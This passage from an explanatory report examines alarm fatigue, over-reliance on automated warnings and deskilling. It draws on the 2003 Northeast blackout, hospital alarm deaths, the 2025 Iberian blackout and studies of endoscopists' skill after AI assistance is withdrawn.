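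Allendoerfer and colleagues urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, mainly because research in other fields had linked them to poor responses. Wickens and colleagues, however, saw no need for major changes to how the system generates alerts. They have the better evidence on the cry-wolf effect, because they compared responses to true alerts at centres with different false-alert rates. But unnecessary alerts still interrupt controllers who are busy with other aircraft, which is a good reason to remove them even if controllers answer every true one. The two studies may not be independent, because both cover five centres of the same kind and Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis.

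### Seeing the problem without the software

Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA, offer another explanation for the missing cry-wolf effect, namely controllers' professionalism and constant involvement in the task. If professionalism alone were enough, nurses and grid operators should resist the effect too.

Wickens found that when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict harder to picture, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. They were more inclined to wait for an alert and less inclined to act when it came. Controllers are presumably just as professional in these cases, which suggests that professionalism isn't enough. Being able to see the problem for themselves probably matters too. The finding also suggests that people in other fields who can't check a prediction may be prone to over-reliance and poor response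 at the same time.

Nurses have some of this independent view. The CONCERN model depends on their unease about patients, and the nurses in the Philadelphia videos often seemed to know which alarms mattered. But a controller can see every aircraft in the sector on one screen, while a nurse with six patients can't see most of them at any given moment. Even at the bedside, the nurse may find no sign of sepsis that is still hours away.

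When a grid operator gets a contingency warning, the overload has not happened yet, and predicting it usually requires software. Experienced operators may know which lines cause trouble on a hot afternoon when a certain power station is out of service, and could use that knowledge to form their own opinion of the warning. However, Svensson argues that growing wind and solar power makes the grid's future state harder to judge.

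Grid operators also get less feedback. An air-traffic controller usually finds out within minutes whether two aircraft were going to meet. The failure that a contingency warning describes usually doesn't happen, so an operator can work for years without learning which warnings were right. In these respects, grid operators seem more like controllers facing a conflict they can't picture than like those who turned an aircraft before the alert. That comparison rests on evidence from aviation, but grid companies could test part of it cheaply. They could ask operators to write down which lines they expect to overload tomorrow before opening the software's forecast, then compare both predictions with a calculation based on the actual conditions.

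## Accident investigations

Logs from ordinary work record what people did after a warning, but rarely why. Accident investigators can often find out why, because they can interview the staff and match phone recordings to computer records minute by minute. A good investigation can show that a kind of failure happens in real work, and how, but even many investigations can't show how often it happens, because investigators seldom look at the days when the same behaviour did no harm.

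### The 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from FirstEnergy's lines in northern Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario. FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that raised an alarm when equipment changed state or went outside its limits. At about 14:14, this software got stuck on one alarm and produced no more, but the operators' screens did not show that it had stopped.

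The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same information by searching many separate displays, but they didn't know they needed to.

| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops | They notice nothing |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP, a neighbouring utility, disconnects briefly | AEP calls at 14:32, but they have no alarm and don't pursue it |
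| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Computer support staff receive automatic pages but don't tell them |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and fails | They don't know |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the server, but the alarms stay frozen | Nobody asks them whether the alarms work |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the 14:27 event | An operator replies that without alarms there is no sign of a problem |
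| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and fails | They don't know |
| 15:35–15:36 | Power stations and MISO, the regional coordinator, report trouble | They suspect a fault on someone else's system |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | At 15:42, one operator tells support staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line fails and the blackout begins to spread | |

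NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software, slightly longer than the 88 minutes that had passed by the 15:42 conversation. They would normally have received scores of routine alarms in that time, so the silence was a sign of trouble. Several paper charts in the control room also began drawing flat lines when the servers failed, but there is no indication that anyone noticed.

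FirstEnergy's operators relied too much on the absence of alarms. They took it as evidence that their lines were working, and gave it more weight than calls from people who could see otherwise. This over-reliance is also a case of automation bias. It can't have been alarm fatigue, because the operators were receiving no alarms. The software had failed before, though not in this way, so they had reason to trust it less. FirstEnergy's confidence may have affected AEP too. A minute after the 15:19 call, AEP's staff decided to treat their own record of the event as a fluke, although a technician had confirmed it at the substation.

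MISO's operators received alarms about FirstEnergy's lines but missed them. The alarms showed only which switches had opened, so operators had to look up the line each switch belonged to. Fatigue may have contributed, but the awkward display is enough to explain why they missed the alarms.

The phone calls look like obvious clues in hindsight because anyone reading the transcripts now knows which callers were right. But some callers were wrong. At 15:45, a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree cause a fault, but named the wrong line, which the operator could see was still carrying power. A MISO operator insisted that a line in southern Ohio was in service an hour after it had failed. A fairer test of the operators' judgement would be to give other operators the same screens and calls without telling them how the day ended. The response to AEP's 15:19 call would probably still look poor,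 because AEP had physical confirmation and FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the switches on their own system.

### What else caused the blackout

NERC defined the causes of the blackout as factors that were each necessary and together sufficient to produce it. It did not list the alarm processor's failure as a cause because it wanted to identify the decisions behind that failure. FirstEnergy had no tool for detecting a failed alarm system. Its support staff did not tell the operators about the server failures or test the alarms properly after the restart. The control room had no wall map or similar overview of the grid, and the company didn't routinely run contingency analysis.

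FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines. The three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so overload didn't cause the failures. NERC considered it extremely unlikely that all three would have failed by chance within about half an hour if the company had cleared the trees.

MISO should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but its predictive software had stopped without anyone noticing, so a lack of predicted overloads didn't mean the grid was safe. To fix an error at midday, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the grid model every five minutes, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Colleagues found out at about 14:40. Wrong information about the southern Ohio line then prevented a usable result until 15:41, when FirstEnergy's third line was failing. NERC concluded that working software would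 have shown MISO the danger soon after 15:05.

Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators a chance to prevent the blackout, but perhaps not a good one. Industry rules allowed them 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after losing the first line, and the second line failed after 26 minutes. Simulations suggest that keeping the fourth line in service would have required cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, roughly an eighth of what FirstEnergy's customers were using. The company could disconnect few customers remotely, and its operators had never practised for such an emergency on a simulator. NERC counted the lack of any system to detect an alarm failure as a necessary cause of the blackout, which assumes that well-informed operators would have acted quickly and drastically enough to prevent it.

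### Counting deaths linked to hospital alarms

Investigators have examined hospital deaths after staff ignored alarms and deaths in which no alarm sounded. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) gives the figures researchers cite most often. The commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. The patient died in 80 of these events, permanently lost some function in 13, and needed extra care or a longer stay in five.

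Staff had inappropriately turned alarms off in 36 of the events. The alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, the alarm couldn't be heard everywhere in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. Some events had more than one of these problems. The Joint Commission also calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but lists it separately from these problems and gives no number for it. Fatigue may lead a nurse to turn off an alarm, but it doesn't explain why an alarm is missing.

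These figures can't show how common such deaths are, because most reporting to the commission is voluntary. The commission itself warns against using them to draw conclusions about frequency or trends. Hospitals are probably much more likely to report a death than a delay that did no harm, so the 82% death rate among reported patients doesn't mean that alarm failures usually kill. Counts also depend on who is reporting. The Joint Commission gives 566 alarm-related deaths in a US Food and Drug Administration database between January 2005 and June 2010, while ECRI Institute (2013), a patient-safety organisation, gives 216 reports from manufacturers for the same period. Zhu and colleagues repeat an estimate that the true number of events may be up to ten times higher than published figures, but this can't be checked while reporting is voluntary.

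Alarms had been turned off in 36 of the events (37%). Turning them off very likely increases the risk to patients, because the monitor can no longer alert staff, but accident reports can't show by how much because they don't include patients who were not harmed. If staff also turned off alarms for 37% of similar patients who came to no harm, the reports would be no evidence that doing so increased the risk.

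### When investigators blame alarm fatigue

In January 2010, a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while the crisis alarm on his monitor was off. Other alarms did work, but according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010), none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing beeps at their station or seeing messages on three hallway signs as the patient's heart slowed and stopped over 20 minutes. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to his death.

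That is plausible, especially with so many nurses and such a long delay. But a nurse who can't recall an alarm may have heard and dismissed it, stopped noticing such sounds, or been unable to hear it over other noise. The hospital took the last possibility seriously enough to assign a nurse in each unit to listen for alarms (Kowalczyk, 2010, *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*). Within a day of the death, it also disabled the alarm off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors, a fix that doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

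State investigators had better evidence at another Massachusetts hospital, where they found that staff lacked urgency about low- and mid-level alarms (Kowalczyk, 2011). Other deaths in the state had different causes. The Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011) describes an 87-year-old man whose monitor showed a flat line for more than two hours because its battery was dead. Nurses checked on him but didn't change the battery, and no alarm sounded when he had a heart attack. Fewer false alarms would not have solved this problem. At a third hospital, a sensor had fallen off a patient's chest, and nurses didn't hear the alarm because someone had turned down the volume.

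People seldom admit to investigators that they were tired of alarms. ECRI's *Telemetry* (2014) describes one nurse who told a hearing that he had turned off a patient's alarms because they "were always going off". The patient later died. The hospital had fired the nurse and he was seeking unemployment benefits, so he had a reason to blame the equipment.

### Nineteen minutes in Aurora

Even a thorough investigation can leave much uncertain, as one did after a death at a hospital in Aurora, Colorado. *Failures by Telemetry Medical Instrument Technicians and Leaders’ Response* (2024), by the inspector general for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), examines the death of a patient in their late sixties with lung cancer in spring 2023. Technicians at the hospital remotely monitored at least 86 beds on several wards and were supposed to tell a nurse immediately about significant changes.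 On the afternoon of the patient's death, the monitor gave four red alarms for low oxygen within six minutes. The technician made the first outgoing call about 19 minutes after the fourth alarm, one minute before staff found the patient without a pulse.

The technician told inspectors that they had notified a nursing assistant. Neither the assistant nor the nurse could remember the patient, and the technician had not filled in the log. The inspection followed an allegation that this technician changed patients' alarm settings and put a communication device on "do not disturb" for long periods. A nurse manager's earlier review had partly confirmed the allegation. The delay could have come from alarm fatigue, deliberate neglect or a message that never reached the nurse. The inspectors' main findings were about supervision, record-keeping and incident reporting.

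They also couldn't determine whether the poor records had affected the patient's care. The patient was gravely ill and had a do-not-resuscitate order, so a faster response might not have prevented the death. Hindsight can also mislead people into assuming that a patient who died after an unanswered alarm would have survived if someone had answered it.

Later that year, a patient at the same hospital had a dangerous heart rhythm while the monitor's alarms were off. As in Ohio, staff received no alarm, but this patient told a nurse about the symptoms. Hours still passed before a technician found the episode on the recording. The patient recovered enough to go home two days later.

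Neither case would have appeared in a count of accepted patient-safety reports. Nobody filed a report on the death, and a safety manager rejected the report on the second patient after nursing leaders opened a separate review of a technician's conduct. The hospital's risk manager said that a report on the death would probably have been rejected too, because the incident looked like misconduct. If other hospitals sort incidents this way, counts will leave out some of the clearest examples of staff turning alarms off or not answering them.

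Staff can also fail to act on a prediction for reasons other than fatigue. VA OIG's *Review of Response to Changes in a Patient's Condition and Quality Reviews* (2025) describes a death in Los Angeles in 2024. Nurses there were supposed to calculate an early warning score, which uses vital signs to identify patients who are getting worse. They did so less often than the rules required and didn't respond properly when the score was high. One nurse didn't know the rules. Another thought the patient's pain came from a known illness and struggled to reach a doctor because the contact details were wrong. The inspectors found serious failures but said the outcome might have been the same without them. Someone who saw only a log of the unanswered high scores could easily mistake these failures for alarm fatigue.

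### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high, which had never caused a blackout in Europe before. Operators in Spain had almost no time to respond, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between losing their first major line and the start of the wider blackout. No AI alert was at fault in Spain, but the case shows that a warning is of little help when people need more time to act than the event allows.

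The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, explains the collapse. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, they disconnect to protect themselves. They then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

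The first large loss, of 355 megawatts in Granada, came at 12:32:57. Twenty seconds later, the three largest losses totalled about 2,000 megawatts, and at 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco disconnected. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation. The final cascade took about 90 seconds from 12:32, when efforts to stabilise the voltage stopped working, or 32 seconds from the Granada loss.

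Spain's operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Power Magazine reports that operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when swings in the grid had pushed the voltage too low. This left them less prepared when the voltage rose too high. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

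An operator who received a perfect alert at 12:32 and trusted it completely would probably still have been too late, because they would have had to check the problem, choose a response and switch the reactors by hand. Reducing false alarms or training people to respond more readily can't help much if the event is over before anyone can act. An alert would have had to come earlier, when the outcome was less certain. The voltage had begun to vary noticeably at 10:30, two hours before the blackout, but an alert based on such variations might also have sounded on many days when nothing followed.

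Faster switching may not have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked correctly but couldn't replace the continuous voltage control that some generators had failed to provide. The company had an interest in blaming the generators, but the expert panel, which named no single cause, also found that conventional generators didn't control voltage effectively and that many renewable plants didn't adjust to voltage at all. Some generators had protection settings that didn't match the requirements, and Spain allowed voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect.

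The investigation was fairly independent. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists a 49-member panel that included staff from the Spanish and Portuguese operators but was led by experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected. Six months after the blackout, Modern Power Systems reported that the panel had struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies and was still missing some of it.

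The slow manual switching is part of the case for automatic voltage control, but one automatic defence also failed that day. As the grid collapsed, equipment in both countries automatically began cutting off customers. Cutting off customers can save a grid that is short of generation, but it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may even have raised the voltage further, because voltage tends to rise on lines that carry less power.

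## Studies of skill after AI assistance is withdrawn

Accident investigators can rarely tell whether years of working with a machine have made people worse at working without it, because nobody measured their performance before the machine arrived. In colonoscopy, however, clinics routinely record how often each doctor finds a growth in the bowel, so researchers can compare doctors' unaided results from before and after they started using AI.

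People use "deskilling" for three problems. A nurse who has worked with sepsis alerts for years may lose the ability to recognise sepsis without them. A nurse who trained on a ward with alerts may never have learned to recognise it. And a nurse who can recognise it may look less carefully because the software is supposed to catch it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, separate the loss of expertise from the loss of chances to acquire it. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling".

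Reduced effort, a lost skill and a skill never learned can all produce the same drop in performance on the day the software is off, but they need different remedies. Effort should recover soon after people realise they are working without the software. People who have lost a skill need practice to rebuild it, and people who never had it need teaching.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI tools mark possible growths on the live video.

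Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) had each done more than 2,000 of the procedures and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, while the doctors were getting used to it.

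| | Procedures | Procedures with an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

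The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and eight cancers in the later period compared with six in the earlier one. So there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare for the study to rule that out.

### What else could explain the fall

The detection rate with AI on is hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and the endoscopists' work had stayed the same, the AI should have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. The actual rate was 25.3%, so something probably lowered detection when AI was used as well.

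The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the endoscopists may have been inspecting the bowel less thoroughly both with and without AI. AI can't make up for a less thorough inspection, because it can only mark growths that come into the camera's view. A comparison with Polish clinics that had no AI in the same months would have helped, since a nationwide change in patients should have lowered detection there too.

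Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's introduction, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the heavier workload could have reduced detection. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. The suspension let the centres take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list, so some of the extra procedures presumably replaced screening ones, and the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less.

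A change in the patients seems the more likely problem. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62). The adjustment for age distinguished only patients under 60 from older ones. More than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the procedure, so the researchers couldn't fully check whether the waiting-list patients were different.

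In patients with at least one adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 1.91 adenomas before and 1.92 after. If they had become worse at spotting adenomas, they should also have missed some of the second and third ones in patients who had several. The similar averages therefore fit a change in patients slightly better than a loss of skill, though the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

The five women endoscopists accounted for about two thirds of the overall decline, with their detection rate dropping from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Five people are too few to show that sex matters here. Budzyń and colleagues note that the biggest drops came at the centres with the highest starting rates, and that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more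 ordinary ones.

In a commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. A shorter time would suggest that the doctor hurried or made less effort. Zhou also found it unclear whether random assignment had placed all the later patients in the group without AI.

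Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a very short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change of habit is more plausible. In a letter published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' (2025) reply to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. They suspect that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. The Polish endoscopists knew when the AI was off, so they can't have been waiting for marks on those days, but they may have kept the habit of searching less.

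Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. This is a reasonable way to use a good tool and would be harmful mainly when the tool failed. But if skill reallocation had happened in Poland, detection with AI on should have been at least as high as before AI was introduced, unless the patients had changed.

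Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also said that if using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, earlier colonoscopy trials that compared days with and without AI would have exaggerated its benefit. Zhou replied that this would be hard to establish without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

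### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often an endoscopist found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

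| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are consistent with anything from a lasting fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. This range narrowly excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, but a smaller fall could have gone undetected.

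Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once people stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors had changed their habits or effort rather than lost a skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results do not come from rival research groups.

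The Norwegian trial could have missed some loss of skill, however. Its experienced endoscopists found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The measure also left out the smallest growths, where AI usually helps most. Every endoscopist went through the three phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. This matters most for the less experienced group, whose last phase came on average 17 months after the first. Three of the seven doctors in that group also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

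*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports results for 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese hospital where doctors used AI for some procedures and not others over three years. Endoscopists who initially found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in procedures without AI, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. These results are evidence against a large decline in unassisted skill, but they don't rule out harm from AI, because the better endoscopists might have improved even faster if they had never used it.

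Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed in the same data that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggest that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers and 16) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. The group thinks the patients probably differed in ways that the matching missed. I find no reason in the published figures to prefer Henry and East's explanation, but if the group is right, those hidden differences could have distorted the detection rates too.

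### People who never learn without the machine

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI, but almost none of that gain remained after the AI was withdrawn, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it doesn't show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from their first day.

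An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. Okumura's group cites a more hopeful retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, in which trainees who started with AI did better colonoscopies later. To test for never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place, researchers would have to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then have both groups work unaided.

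In September 2026, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a position paper on AI by DeCamp and colleagues for the American College of Physicians. According to RheumNow, the paper makes resisting deskilling part of a physician's competence. This is a statement of professional duty and adds no measurements of whether doctors are losing skills.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. The new techniques had removed much of the need for the old skill, but clinicians still need to be able to recognize sepsis when a hospital's sepsis software goes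 down.

### Which skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan their instruments and handle the controls, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

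In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. This finding could still be consistent with Casner's result, because a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still fly safely. But neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so some of the differences may have existed before the pilots used it.

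If the pattern seen in cockpits holds elsewhere, people may keep their manual skills but lose track of what is going on. A nurse would still know how to take a pulse or set up a drip, but might be slower to connect a rising pulse with a confused answer. Nobody has tested this on a ward.

### Restarting a dead grid

Grid operators also have skills they almost never use, such as performing a black start after a total blackout. A few power stations that can start without outside electricity energise nearby lines, which supply the equipment that other stations need to start. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too much demand at once could bring the system down again. They also have to match separate live areas of the grid before joining them. Spanish and Portuguese operators had to rebuild their grids in April 2025, but many operators will never do it outside a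 training exercise.

The North American reliability standard EOP-005-3 requires transmission operators to train their control-room staff in power restoration every year, covering the restoration plan, the order in which to restore supplies, and how to reconnect live areas. A companion standard, EOP-006-3, requires regional coordinators to hold two restoration drills or simulations a year. These rules set a minimum amount of practice, but they don't show how much an operator still remembers ten months after the last session, or whether someone who handled a rehearsed scenario could handle an unfamiliar one.

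Black start is also a poor guide to how AI will affect operators' skills, because their lack of practice at it comes from the rarity of blackouts rather than from automation. The everyday work of devising switching plans is a better guide, because operators will practise it less if tools such as GridOptions supply the options. As with the pilots, the knowledge at risk is less about how to operate a switch than about how doing so will affect the rest of the network.

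A grid company could test whether operators lose skill by having them solve past overloads without the AI tools, once before the tools become routine and again a year later, and comparing them with operators who had not used the tools. Once everyone uses the tools, the company can no longer measure a baseline.

### From marked growths to predictive alerts

The colonoscopy results are hard to apply to ward monitoring because the tasks differ. In colonoscopy, the AI marks something already on the screen, and finding it is a purely visual task. To notice that a patient is deteriorating, nurses also rely on conversation, touch and knowledge of how the patient looked the day before, and they keep doing so whether or not the software is running.

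Exposure to the software also differs. The Polish endoscopists used AI in about half of their procedures in the later period, and it ran throughout each of those examinations. The San Diego nurses received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month, which should do little harm if dependence comes from following prompts. But if it comes from taking the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient is fine, the nurses are exposed on every shift, because the software scores their patients continuously.

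Some evidence suggests that people search differently when an AI flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. Because the readers had the AI when their sensitivity fell, the drop reflects over-reliance rather than lost skill. It would become a skill problem if readers kept searching the same way without AI.

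Hospitals have no routine measure of how well nurses notice deterioration, equivalent to the adenoma detection rate. They could record the time between a patient's first abnormal vital signs and a nurse's call for help, and compare wards before they had alerts, while they had them and after switching them off. The Saudi SCREEN trial ran its software with the warnings hidden for a period, which could supply the "before" figures. Hiding the warnings again would be much harder to justify, because the trial's adjusted results suggest that they save lives. Planned software outages may be the most practical chance to measure how nurses do without alerts, although staff who expect an outage may watch their patients more closely than they would after an unexpected failure.

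## Tests of ways to reduce alarm fatigue and over-reliance

A fall in the number of alarms doesn't show that patients are safer, because a remedy can remove useful alarms too. A convincing test also measures how staff respond to the remaining warnings, whether patients come to harm, and how many real events staff missed because the remedy had removed the warning. Very few tests do all of this.

Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, found 17 studies of remedies in intensive care, only one of them a randomised trial. They report less alarm fatigue in 12 studies, but a statistically significant reduction in only three. Seven of the 12 measured possible causes of fatigue, such as the number of alarms or the noise on the ward, rather than fatigue itself. In another of the 12, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service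 are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded that new alarm settings and a standard training session did not do enough to reduce nurses' alarm fatigue.

Gul, Intepeler and Bektas pooled seven studies and found no significant effect on alarm fatigue. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) found that researchers rarely assessed what happened to patients. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports less fatigue and fewer alarm-related problems after a programme in a Chinese surgical recovery room. But the study excluded patients who needed an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a group in which a missed alarm could well have done harm.

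### Wider limits and short delays

The simplest way to reduce the number of alarms is to let a reading go further outside the normal range, or stay there longer, before the monitor sounds. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* estimates how this would affect low-oxygen alarms, using 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients on general wards. The table gives the expected number of these alarms per patient per day.

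| Delay before the alarm sounds | Limit of 81% | Limit of 85% | Limit of 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

Lowering the alarm limit from 89% to 85% removes about five alarms in six. Lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes roughly 40%. McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022) similarly estimated, from more than 150,000 hours of recordings, that a limit of 80% instead of 88% would cut alarms by 88% and that a 15-second delay would remove 71% of the rest, leaving about 3 alarms in 100. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson), a summary by the editor of a critical-care newsletter, describes a University of Utah study in which a 19-second delay would have removed 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no action.

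These are calculations from old recordings, so they can't show how the new settings would affect nurses or patients. They also make it easy to choose a limit because of how many alarms it removes. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the limit for systolic blood pressure from 80 to 75 mmHg could remove up to 68% of low-pressure alarms, but it also cites a survey in which the limit anaesthetists considered reasonable averaged 86 mmHg.

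A heart unit in Boston tested new alarm settings on real patients. Staff slightly widened the heart-rate limits and cut back alarms that reset themselves. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they also raised the alarms that most often came before real emergencies to "crisis" level, which nurses had to answer every time. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from nearly 88,000 a week to 9,967. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*, no patient came to harm from a missed heart problem, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest halved. But according to ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, the pilot lasted only six weeks. A single unit has few cardiac arrests in that time, so the halving may be due to chance, and the pilot may have been too short for a rare missed event to occur.

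Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire used much wider limits and followed patients for longer. Its system alerted nurses when a patient's oxygen fell below 80% or their heart rate went below 50 or above 140 (Taenzer and Blike, 2012, *Postoperative Monitoring*). The nurse's pager went off only after the reading had stayed past the limit for more than 30 seconds, according to Health Data Management's *Pulse Oximetry System Slashes Rescue Events*. Dartmouth Medical School (2010) reported that emergency rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. When the hospital extended the system, results improved on the other surgical units but not on the medical ones.

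This is better evidence than a count of alarms, because it measures events that matter to patients. But most of these patients had no continuous monitoring before, so the results suggest that a monitor that rarely sounds is better than checking patients every few hours. They don't show that a limit of 80% is as safe as a limit of 90%.

### Adjusting alarms for individual patients

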